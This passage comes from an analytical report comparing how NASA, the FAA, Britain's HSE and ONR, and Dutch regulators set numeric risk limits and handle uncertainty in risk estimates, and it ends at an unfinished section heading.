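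Under a 1 in 150 threshold, raising r from 1 to 9 lowers the allowed modelled risk from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,500, a factor of five. The Shuttle's 95th percentile differs from its mean by a factor of only 1.4. Deciding which past systems a new vehicle resembles can therefore matter much more than choosing the compliance statistic, and it relies on judgements about management that a programme would find awkward to make about itself.

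Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) write in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that models of how reliability grows with experience describe past programmes well but predict first-flight risk only weakly. Their main lesson is that a new launcher, unless it is unlike its predecessors, has a very real chance of at least one failure in its first several flights.

Reducing the margin as flights accumulate is also difficult. Benjamin and colleagues find that the total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, and they set the margin to zero after 125 if the risk has clearly levelled off. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk instead fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and barely improved over the first 25 flights. A margin that halved every 40 flights would have shrunk by about a third before Challenger's last launch, although NASA had not fixed the main dangers.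 Risk can also rise. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, in response to a federal directive, more debris struck the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

The number of flights is therefore a poor measure of how much UU risk remains. Groen observes that most risk in a new design comes from lack of validation, which suggests measuring how much of the design the flights and tests have validated instead. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend investigating every anomaly, including those that do not look like near misses. O-ring leaks and foam strikes had both occurred on earlier flights, and NASA had failed to recognise what they implied.

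Even thorough investigation may not bring the margin to zero, because some UU risk may be inherent in the system and each fix can introduce new ways to fail. Youngblood and Dezfuli therefore call it "a hope, rather than an insight" that a PRA gives the risk of a mature vehicle. They treat the PRA result as a rough upper bound on the reliability the vehicle could eventually reach.

### What NASA has adopted

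Dezfuli and colleagues say that NASA does not specify how to account for UU scenarios in its thresholds, but they expect the thresholds to refer to the actual risk, including UU scenarios. The gap between NASA's threshold of 1 in 150 for station missions and its requirement of 1 in 270 could serve as a margin, but it would cover UU risk only up to 0.8 times the modelled risk. That is less than Benjamin and colleagues recommend for even the most favourable new system.

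The origin of another threshold makes the omission more serious. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) recounts that NASA wanted new vehicles to be at least as safe during ascent and entry as the Shuttle was at the end of its life. NASA used the Shuttle's PRA to set this threshold at 1 in 300. By then the Shuttle had flown for three decades and its worst UU scenarios had come to light. By the 2014 guidelines, a new capsule with the same modelled risk would be at least twice as dangerous on its first flights.

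The 2025 guidance warns that PRA results can understate risk, especially for systems in development, but it gives no numerical margin for UU risks and no method for calculating one. It recommends conservative design and redundancy as protection. Its requirements are illustrative, for NASA organisations to adapt. Under them, developers would submit an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and its supporting analyses would address the potential for UU risks at the main design reviews. NASA still lists the 2014 handbook, which contains the margin method, alongside the guidance, so a programme can use the method but does not have to.

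## The fleet average with no stated confidence level: aircraft certification

Airliner designs also have to meet numeric risk targets, but regulators apply each target to one kind of failure and compare it with that failure's average probability over every flight the fleet will make. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates an airliner's systems, such as its hydraulics, electrics and flight controls, mainly through section 25.1309 of its airworthiness rules. The section describes acceptable probabilities almost entirely in words. The numbers are in a non-binding advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), which sets out one acceptable way to comply.

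### From severity to probability

An applicant first lists the failure conditions, meaning the dangerous states that failures could put the aircraft in, and grades each by severity. More severe conditions must be less likely.

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the rules | Meaning of the term | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Expected at least once in each aircraft's life | About 10⁻³ |
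| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | Not expected in each aircraft's life, but may happen several times across many aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | About 10⁻⁹ |

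The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that system failures caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers.

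The target therefore applies to each failure condition, and the FAA does not ask applicants to add up the probabilities of all the conditions. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk that the British regulators intended.

The 10⁻⁹ limit also matches the verbal standard less closely as a fleet grows. If a popular type flies 300 million hours, a condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 26% chance of happening at least once, and 100 such conditions would together cause about 30 accidents. The FAA says these probability values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests the condition can occur.

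### Average probability per flight hour

The quantity that applicants compare with these limits is the average probability per flight hour. The FAA defines it as the number of times a failure condition will occur, by prediction, in the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, analysts treat an aircraft's life as a series of N identical flights of average length T. They calculate the probability P of the failure condition on each flight, average over the flights and divide by the length:

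average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / (N × T)

Suppose two identical channels, A and B, control a vital function, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the average flight time T is five hours. The probability that a given channel fails during a flight is 1 − exp(−λT), which is almost exactly λT, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. If mechanics check both channels before every flight, the probability of losing both on one flight is the square of that, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by five hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, half the limit.

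Now suppose that nothing alerts the crew when B fails, and that mechanics check it only every ten flights. Engineers call this a latent failure. The probability that B has failed is λT by the end of the first flight after a check, 2λT by the end of the second, and 10λT by the end of the tenth. The average over the ten flights is 5.5λT, so the system's average probability of failure per flight hour is 5.5 times what it was before.

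| How often mechanics check channel B | Average probability that B has failed by the end of a flight | Average probability of losing both, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before every flight | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Every 3 flights | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Every 10 flights | 2.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.75 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Every 20 flights | 5.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁹ |

This calculation should use the failure rates of mature components, after early defects have disappeared and before parts wear out. As with NASA's older estimates, the result applies to a settled design rather than the first aircraft delivered.

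The divisor is also disputed. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* describes a system that can cause a catastrophe only in the first half-hour of a flight, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, dividing by flight length gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. On one that makes two-hour flights, the same system gives 5 × 10⁻⁹. The FAA instead tells applicants to divide by one hour when a danger exists only in one phase of flight, so that a long cruise does not lower the result. That method gives 10⁻⁸ for both aircraft.

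MathPages, a website whose author helped update the industry's safety assessment standard, calls this a mistake because dividing by flight length is meant to compare aircraft by deaths per passenger-mile. The FAA's method makes more sense for limiting the risk of each trip. For the long-haul aircraft, the choice of method changes the result by a factor of ten.

### Imprecise failure rates

The average probability per flight hour is an expected value that averages over random component failures, but not over uncertainty in the failure rates themselves. The formula takes a single value for each rate, and the FAA does not specify whether that value should be a mean, a median or an upper percentile of the values the rate might take.

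The FAA concedes that component failure data are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates, and gives this as its reason for setting limits "on the order of" values such as 10⁻⁹. A result can still count as compliant at up to three times the limit for catastrophic and hazardous conditions, and up to twice the limit for major conditions. The FAA may accept a larger factor case by case. Under this reading, the two-channel system passes if it is checked every ten flights and fails if it is checked every 20.

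The FAA also wants applicants to account for the uncertainty "in a conservative way that does not compromise safety". Imprecise data are thus a reason both to accept a result above the limit and to make the estimate more pessimistic. Because the FAA names no confidence level, an applicant who reports 3 × 10⁻⁹ may be giving either a median or a cautious figure that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. If it is the median of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the mean is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ and the 95th percentile is 3 × 10⁻⁸.

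The problem is worse in redundant systems, because identical channels share any error in the assumed failure rate. An error factor of 10 makes the mean probability of a double failure about seven times higher, as with two identical pumps. Even with checks before every flight, this probability rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is outside the factor of three.

Some inputs come from the FAA's own list of accepted probabilities for weather and operating conditions, which applicants may use without further justification. The list has two entries for how often a flight gets into a condition that requires a stall warning. One is 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and the other is 4 in a million, from a Dutch research institute. An applicant's choice between them changes the result by a factor of 2,500.

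The analysis assigns no probability to human error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew will respond correctly.

The guidance is more specific for novel systems, which have the least data. If applicants cannot validate assumptions that decide whether a design complies, they should build extra conservatism into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds across the plausible range of assumptions. The second option is a sensitivity test, which can partly substitute for an upper percentile if the range is wide enough. The FAA leaves it to the applicant to justify the width. Once the aircraft is in service, operating data can justify relaxing the conservatism, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks.

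The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has parallel rules (CS 25.1309) and guidance (AMC 25.1309), and the FAA has aligned its severity classes and probability terms with them. Sassofia (2024), a training company, restates the European guidance with the same approximate limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions. An applicant seeking approval from both agencies therefore faces no firmer statistical rule in Europe, though the agencies differ on some details of the calculation.

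### The flight with a hidden fault

A fleet average can be low even when some flights are dangerous. In the two-channel example with checks every ten flights, about one flight in 4,400 takes off with channel B already failed. On those flights the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000, about 3,600 times the average. These flights account for 82% of the total risk, and neither the crew nor the passengers can know they are on one.

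Engineers call this "specific risk". Until 2024, US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft that a hidden (latent) failure could leave one further failure away from disaster. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed this, after accidents and incidents that the agency attributed partly to weak design standards for latent failures.

Under the new rule, designers have to eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition wherever this is practical, and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden to a minimum. Stricter tests apply when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must show three things:

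- Adding further fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup, is impractical.
- With any one hidden fault already present, the average probability of catastrophe from all the active failures that could follow is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- For each active failure, the probabilities of all the hidden faults that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

The 1/1000 limit applies at the end of the interval between checks, when a hidden fault is most likely to be present. The fault's probability at that point is its failure rate multiplied by the length of the interval. With checks every ten flights, the probability of a hidden fault in channel B reaches 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the limit. When B has failed, the remaining risk is A's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which equals the other limit.

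The overall target still applies. A design at both new limits would have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the target. If the hidden fault has a probability of 1/1000, the remaining risk can be at most 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The advisory circular includes an example with pairs of failures that easily meet the fleet-average target but fail the new tests. In one pair, a hidden fault occurs at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4/1000, which fails the 1/1000 test. The active failure that would complete the accident occurs at only 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the probability of the combination is at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

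Another hidden fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being present, but it leaves the aircraft exposed to two active failures, with rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The combined average risk is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. On a flight with that fault, however, the risk is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the remote limit even with the factor of two.

The FAA first proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures it took to cause an accident. The final rule keeps the limit only for the two-failure cases. In other cases, meeting 1/1000 is one acceptable way for a designer to show that they have minimised the time a failure stays hidden. The FAA lets a failure stay hidden longer when meeting 1/1000 would require invasive maintenance at the airport gate, where mechanics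 might introduce new faults.

The rule still allows a flight with a hidden fault to have a risk 10,000 times the catastrophic target, as long as such flights are rare. It limits how much risk can vary by chance from one flight to another, but it relies on the same failure rates as the average and doesn't address uncertainty in them.

### The disputed averaging formula

In the 2024 circular, the FAA also rewrote Appendix F, which explains how to average over flights. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the new version is unusable for latent failures. The older method, which EASA still uses, adds up the probabilities for all N flights and divides by N. The new formula for a latent failure takes the probability that the component has failed by the end of one unspecified flight and divides that by N.

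The printed formula contains this error. Its effect is clearest when an analyst picks the last flight before a check. In the two-channel example, channel B's probability of having failed by then is 10λT. Dividing by ten gives λT, the same value as if mechanics had checked B before every flight, so the interval between checks cancels out. With a check every 1,000 flights, the formula would still give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole system, although the correct average is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

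According to a MathPages article, the FAA may have wanted to count how often a fault arises instead of how many flights are made with it present. The article uses an example to show why this would be wrong. Suppose a hidden fault that leaves an aircraft one failure from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights in that state if mechanics find the fault after ten flights each time, but 70,000 if they find it after 10,000. The risk is 1,000 times greater in the second case, although the fault arises equally often.

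The FAA's own definition can cause this confusion because it counts predicted occurrences. The distinction matters for hidden faults that contribute to a catastrophe and for major conditions that can themselves stay hidden. It hardly matters for the catastrophe itself, because that condition does not persist from one flight to the next.

The error may do little damage in practice. The text beside the formula still gives the correct method, which is to calculate the probability for each flight, add the results and divide by the number of flights. Applicants can also propose the older formula, since the circular describes only one means of compliance. But according to MathPages, the FAA made the change after public consultation on the draft, so outside engineers had no chance to catch the error.

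### Independence and development assurance

The main protection against a wrong failure rate is the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the applicant calculates it to be. The FAA allows a few narrow exceptions. One is for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, though applicants may not use probability to argue this. Another is for failures that would be catastrophic only in combination with weather or operating conditions that are extremely remote.

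Under the rule, nobody has to accept a claim that a single part fails only once in a billion hours, a rate far too low to show by testing. If two channels are both checked before every five-hour flight, each can fail about once in 70,000 hours (1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour) and the pair still meets the target. Airlines can observe rates like that in service. If the rate is three times higher than expected, the risk of losing both channels rises ninefold. That is serious, but much less so than relying on a single part whose failure rate is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

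This protection depends on the channels being independent. In the example, if one in 1,000 of a channel's failures also disabled the other channel, those shared failures would add 10⁻⁸ per flight hour to the risk, 20 times the risk calculated with checks before every flight. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Engineers look for shared causes by examining what sits close together in each part of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a burst tyre could damage, and what errors in design or maintenance could affect several channels at once.

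Software needs a different approach, because identical copies contain identical mistakes. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, such as a mistake in a requirement or in code, and the calculation includes no failure rate for software errors. Exhaustive testing is often impossible, because engineers cannot identify every state a complex system might enter.

For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process of checking that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is stricter when a malfunction would have worse effects. Its stated aim is "an adequate level of confidence", which is a judgement about the quality of the work and has no percentage attached. A flight-control program may go through the strictest process and still contain a fatal error, which would not change the calculated 10⁻⁹.

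The evidence for this approach is the safety record of the aircraft certified with it. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde numbers because safety in service remains acceptable. That record supports the combination of redundancy, engineering judgement and calculation. It is much weaker evidence that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is accurate, since redundancy and judgement may have compensated for errors in the estimates.

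### Where aviation does state a confidence level

Aviation rules specify both a probability and a confidence level for the strength of materials. Under section 25.613, in eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, a designer must choose strength values that the material will meet with both. If the failure of a single member would destroy the integrity of a component, the requirement is 99% probability with 95% confidence. In redundant structure, where other members can take over the load, the requirement is 90% probability with 95% confidence.

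The 99% accounts for the variation in strength between pieces of metal, which is aleatory uncertainty. The 95% accounts for the epistemic uncertainty that comes from testing only a limited number of pieces, and it makes the design value a one-sided confidence limit.

One simple method is to break a number of specimens and use the lowest strength found. To have 95% confidence that at least 99% of the material is stronger than that, engineers need 299 specimens, or 29 if the claim covers only 90% of the material. Assumptions about the shape of the strength distribution can reduce these numbers. A manufacturer can break enough specimens to support such a claim, but can't run enough test flights to support a similar claim about catastrophic failures.

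The rules on fuel tanks deal with a narrower uncertainty, which is that a simulation of too few flights might give a low average by luck. Vapour in a tank can explode only under certain conditions, and CustomsMobile's copy of the rules allows a tank to be flammable for no more than 3% of the time under evaluation, on average across the fleet. Appendix N prescribes a computer simulation that draws a random flight length, air temperature and fuel flash point for each flight. CustomsMobile's copy of the appendix sets a stricter pass mark for smaller simulations.

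| Limit on the fleet average | Pass mark with 10,000 simulated flights | Pass mark with 100,000 | Pass mark with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.91% | 2.98% | 3.00% |
| 7% (some older designs) | 6.79% | 6.96% | 7.00% |

The appendix does not state a confidence level for these allowances, and they do not seem to correspond to a fixed one. When the number of flights rises tenfold, ordinary sampling error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, but the allowance under the 7% limit shrinks by a factor of about five, from 0.21 to 0.04 percentage points.

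The allowance covers random sampling error, which an applicant can make negligible by simulating more flights, but not errors in the inputs. The FAA fixes the distributions of temperature, flash point and flight length, and the applicant supplies a model of how the tank heats and cools, validated with ground and flight tests. If that model predicts temperatures a few degrees too low, simulating more flights will not correct the error.

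## The cautious best estimate: tolerability of risk in Britain

British safety regulators, like the FAA, compare risk estimates with round numbers and do not specify a confidence level. But in Britain, an operator whose risk is below the limit must still reduce it until the cost of going further would be out of all proportion to the benefit.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, developed this approach for nuclear power. In 1986 the inspector who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after an inquiry into a reactor planned for Hinkley Point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries.

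### Three bands

HSE divides risk into three bands according to a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

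The limit for workers comes from accident statistics. In 1992 HSE found that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death was about the most any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home.

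HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, roughly one-twentieth of the limit.

A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the oil, gas and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. In 1992, HSE had given a limit from the same study as 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, as HSE's guidance assumes, the 2001 limit of 50 deaths is ten times stricter.

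The Canvey estimate was also deliberately pessimistic. HSE warned that some of its estimates of major accidents might be up to ten times too high. If the Canvey figure was ten times too high, ministers had accepted a real frequency nearer 1 in 50,000. A later site that met the same limit on a realistic estimate could then be ten times as dangerous as Canvey.

### Caution without a percentile

British analysts compare such limits with a "cautious best estimate", a realistic estimate that errs on the safe side where knowledge is poor. In its 1992 text, HSE called this practice a "rule of conservatism" and said the figures it uses "are generally on the cautious side". The rule does not specify how cautious they should be. In 2001, HSE mentioned confidence limits as an established way to represent sparse data, but it did not set any for the bands.

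A cautious best estimate can therefore fall almost anywhere in the upper half of the distribution. Suppose an analyst reports a figure ten times the median of a lognormal distribution. If the error factor is 10, that figure is the 95th percentile. If the error factor is 100, it is only about the 79th percentile and a fifth of the mean, so NASA's rule of using the mean would be stricter than the British rule.

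HSE also raised its estimates to allow for what the models left out. In 1988 it put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million per year from plant failure alone. It widened this to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for human error and other factors that analysts could not then quantify. HSE added its margin for missing risks to the estimate, whereas Benjamin and colleagues proposed subtracting one from the limit. HSE's allowance of up to ten times matches the biggest gap that Benjamin and colleagues found, but it rests on a judgement that good design can keep the missing factors within that range.

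HSE instead capped the reliability that could be claimed for computers that shut down reactors. In 1992 it considered about 1 in 10,000 per demand to be the lowest failure probability that anyone could justify for software, and British designs had to include a simpler backup system that did not rely on software.

HSE did not want anyone to take the final figures literally. It explained that when analysts put the chance of a serious failure at 1 in a million per year, they mean that it is about a hundred times less likely than a familiar risk such as dying in a road accident.

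### Who is at risk, and how much is known

Some of the caution comes from the choice of the person at risk. HSE usually calculates risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, its examples are a child who is always in the nearest house, someone who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as is plausible, and someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout a release in the worst weather. Few real neighbours face risks that high. The method also stops an employer from meeting a limit by replacing staff before any of them has been exposed for long.

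For new housing near chemical plants, HSE calculates the chance of a "dangerous dose", which could kill susceptible people and would injure or severely distress most others. HSE advises against substantial housing developments where that chance is above 10 in a million per year. Most people would survive such a dose, so this is stricter than the same limit on the risk of death. Dutch rules prescribe many of the inputs to such calculations, but under HSE's general framework analysts have to justify their own.

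HSE becomes more precautionary as uncertainty increases. When analysts understand both the likelihood and the consequences fairly well, they carry out a conventional risk assessment and test its assumptions. If the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the accident will happen and concentrates on the consequences. If the consequences are very uncertain, it assumes particular ones, for instance that a suspected carcinogen causes cancer. These assumed scenarios range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible.

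At that extreme, there is no distribution to take a mean or percentile from. HSE invokes the precautionary principle only if evidence or a plausible causal theory gives good reason to expect serious harm. It distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, which means that nobody is aware of a relevant factor. To guard against ignorance, it consults many disciplines and shows outsiders its reasoning early.

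### What happens below the limit

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if it can prove that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

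The courts have never put a number on gross disproportion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, divided the cost of a measure by the monetary value of its benefits. It assumed that the acceptable ratio was at least 1 in the tolerable band and rose with the risk, perhaps to 10.

The duty to keep reducing risk makes the choice of compliance statistic less important. Suppose the estimated risk to each worker at a plant is 1 in 2,000 per year, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. At the high end it would be 1 in 200, five times the limit, so whether the plant may operate could depend on whether compliance is judged by a best estimate or an upper percentile. If the estimate were 1 in 20,000 with the same uncertainty, the true risk would be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000, and the plant would be in the tolerable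 band under either statistic.

The uncertainty can still affect what the second plant has to buy. Suppose it has 100 workers and will run for another 20 years, and a new safety system would halve their risk. The table uses HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for preventing a death, a disproportion factor of 3 and no discounting.

| True annual risk per worker | Deaths the system would prevent | Value of the benefit | Most the employer must spend |
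|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | £500,000 | £1.5 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.005 | £5,000 | £15,000 |

The employer must install a £10,000 system and may refuse a £2 million one, whichever estimate is right. Between £15,000 and £1.5 million, whether the employer must install the system depends on the estimate. This range is wider if the disproportion factor rises with the risk, as HSE expects. The mean is the natural statistic because the test compares expected harm with cost. An error in the estimate could still lead to the wrong decision about the system, but it would not determine whether the whole plant is lawful.

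Many decisions are made without this calculation. HSE expects employers to follow established good practice whatever the risk estimate, and finds that this controls the risk effectively in most cases. A machine needs a guard even if someone calculates that accidents are rare. The COMAH guidance called for deeper analysis as the risk approached the intolerable boundary, where errors matter most. Even there, HSE told inspectors to treat the results of its quick methods for multiple-death accidents as indications rather than absolute values.

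### Two kinds of estimate for nuclear plants

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became a separate regulator in 2014, has turned the bands into numerical targets. A basic safety level marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk, and a basic safety objective marks the start of the broadly acceptable band. In *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), ONR asks for conservative estimates for some targets and best estimates for others.

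| What the target limits | Type of estimate | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to a person off site, from faults more frequent than 1 in 1,000 per year | Conservative | 1 millisievert | 0.01 millisieverts |
| Dose to a person off site, from design-basis faults rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year | Conservative | 100 millisieverts | 0.01 millisieverts |
| Yearly risk of death to a person off site, from accidents | Best estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
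| Yearly risk of accidents causing 100 or more deaths | Best estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The first two rows belong to design-basis analysis, which checks that a plant can withstand the faults its designers must plan for. Doses are in millisieverts, and people in Britain receive about two a year from natural sources. The analyst assumes the worst weather and a person who stays at the point of greatest dose throughout the release, and counts emergency measures only if they are very likely to work.

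The last two rows use PRA, which British regulators call probabilistic safety analysis. It covers a much wider range of accidents, and ONR wants realistic assumptions about where people are and how they live. The term "best estimate" does not specify whether to use a mean or a median. ONR mentions a 95th percentile when it explains whose dose to calculate, but this refers to people whose habits expose them more than most of their neighbours, not to uncertainty about the accident rate.

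That uncertainty can be far more than tenfold. For radioactive iodine from a large loss-of-coolant accident, ONR gives illustrative uncertainty factors of 5 to 50 for the amount released, 10 for its spread through the air, 2 to 20 for its transfer into food, and 3 for the cancer risk from a given dose. If these are independent and are roughly equivalent to error factors, the combined error factor is between about 20 and 250. Even at 20, the 95th percentile is 400 times the 5th, whereas the basic safety level for individual risk is only 100 times the objective. The uncertainty range could therefore span all three bands, even before counting uncertainty about how often the accident happens. ONR tells inspectors that safety cases should not rely too heavily on absolute risk figures without empirical support.

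ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) therefore treats the targets, except for the legal dose limits, as guidance for inspectors. If a plant exceeds any other basic safety level, ONR considers shutting it down or restricting it. The plant may continue to operate only if the operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. When the risk is below the objectives, ONR generally stops pressing for improvements, but the operator still has a legal duty to make them.

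### When caution misleads

Critics of conservative analysis object that pessimistic assumptions compound, as in the earlier example with three inputs. HSE reports the argument that limits on individual risk often lead regulators to rely on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. Decisions based on these worst cases can alarm the public needlessly or require safety measures at disproportionate cost.

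Pessimism can also make a plant less safe. ONR warns that overly conservative assumptions about severe accidents may lead an operator to conclude, wrongly, that no further improvement is practicable. Suppose a reactor's containment would fail in 20% of core meltdowns, and a new cooling system would cut that to 5%. An analyst who assumes that containment always fails will find no benefit from the system, so the operator will have no reason to install it.

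Being more cautious about one option than another can make the riskier option look safer. For example, an ageing waste store might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, or about 0.5% over 50 years, while emptying it now would carry a one-off risk of 0.1%. Emptying it is clearly safer. But if an analyst multiplies only the risk of emptying it by ten, as a precaution because that risk is less familiar, it becomes 1% and leaving the waste in place looks better. ONR recommends best estimates, supported by sensitivity analysis, for balancing such short-term and long-term risks.

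ONR still uses conservative data and assumptions as its standard approach to most uncertainties, because they give some confidence that a plant which passes is safe. That reasoning is sound when the only question is whether a barrier is strong enough, since pessimistic assumptions can then err only towards caution, but it fails when choosing between two options or valuing an improvement.

A best estimate can miss what ONR calls a cliff edge. If the most likely flood stops just below the top of a sea wall, a best-estimate analysis shows no damage, but a slightly higher flood might disable every pump at once. ONR expects operators to look for such cases by varying their assumptions, whichever kind of estimate they compare with the target.

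## The prescribed calculation: Dutch rules for living near hazardous sites

Two British analysts can defend different cautious best estimates for the same plant. Dutch law removes most of that freedom for chemical plants, fuel depots and similar sites, because the state sets the failure rates, accident scenarios and software. Authorities then compare the output with a numeric limit.

### The limit for one person and the benchmark for groups

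The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree known as Bevi, made the limit law. The limit applies to location-specific risk, the yearly probability that a person who stays at a given place continuously and without protection dies as a direct result of an accident at the site. At most homes, and at schools, hospitals and large offices, this probability may not exceed 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. At restaurants, sports halls and scattered houses, the same figure is only a guide value. Under the decree, public authorities may not permit a new site, or approve new housing near an existing one, if the calculated risk at a vulnerable building exceeds the limit.

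Each site has its own limit of 10⁻⁶. According to *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, policy in the 1980s also capped the combined risk from all sites at 10⁻⁵. In practice, authorities assumed nobody was exposed to more than ten sources and checked only the limit for each one. Later legislation dropped the cap on the total. As with Concorde's 100 failure conditions, the total depends on the assumed number of sources. Someone living near 15 sites, each exactly at the limit, faces a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the old cap.

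For group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, Bevi gave comparison values of 10⁻⁵ per year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, 10⁻⁷ for at least 100 and 10⁻⁹ for at least 1,000. These values lie on the curve 10⁻³/N², where N is the number of deaths, so the value falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10. For 50 deaths the curve gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times lower than HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. However, the Dutch values are only for orientation, and an authority may approve a project that exceeds them if the authority justifies its decision.

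In January 2024 the Environment and Planning Act replaced Bevi. The new rules kept the 10⁻⁶ limit and added attention areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. Gemeenteblad (2024) describes attention areas as places where people indoors are not sufficiently protected against an accident without extra measures, and municipalities may decide how to protect them. The boundaries depend on how far an accident's effects reach and hardly at all on its likelihood. The calculation counts any effect with a frequency above 10⁻²⁰ per year, an arbitrary figure low enough to include every scenario. If a failure frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, the area where the risk exceeds 10⁻⁶ may be badly wrong, but the attention areas stay the same.

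### The calculation for one tank

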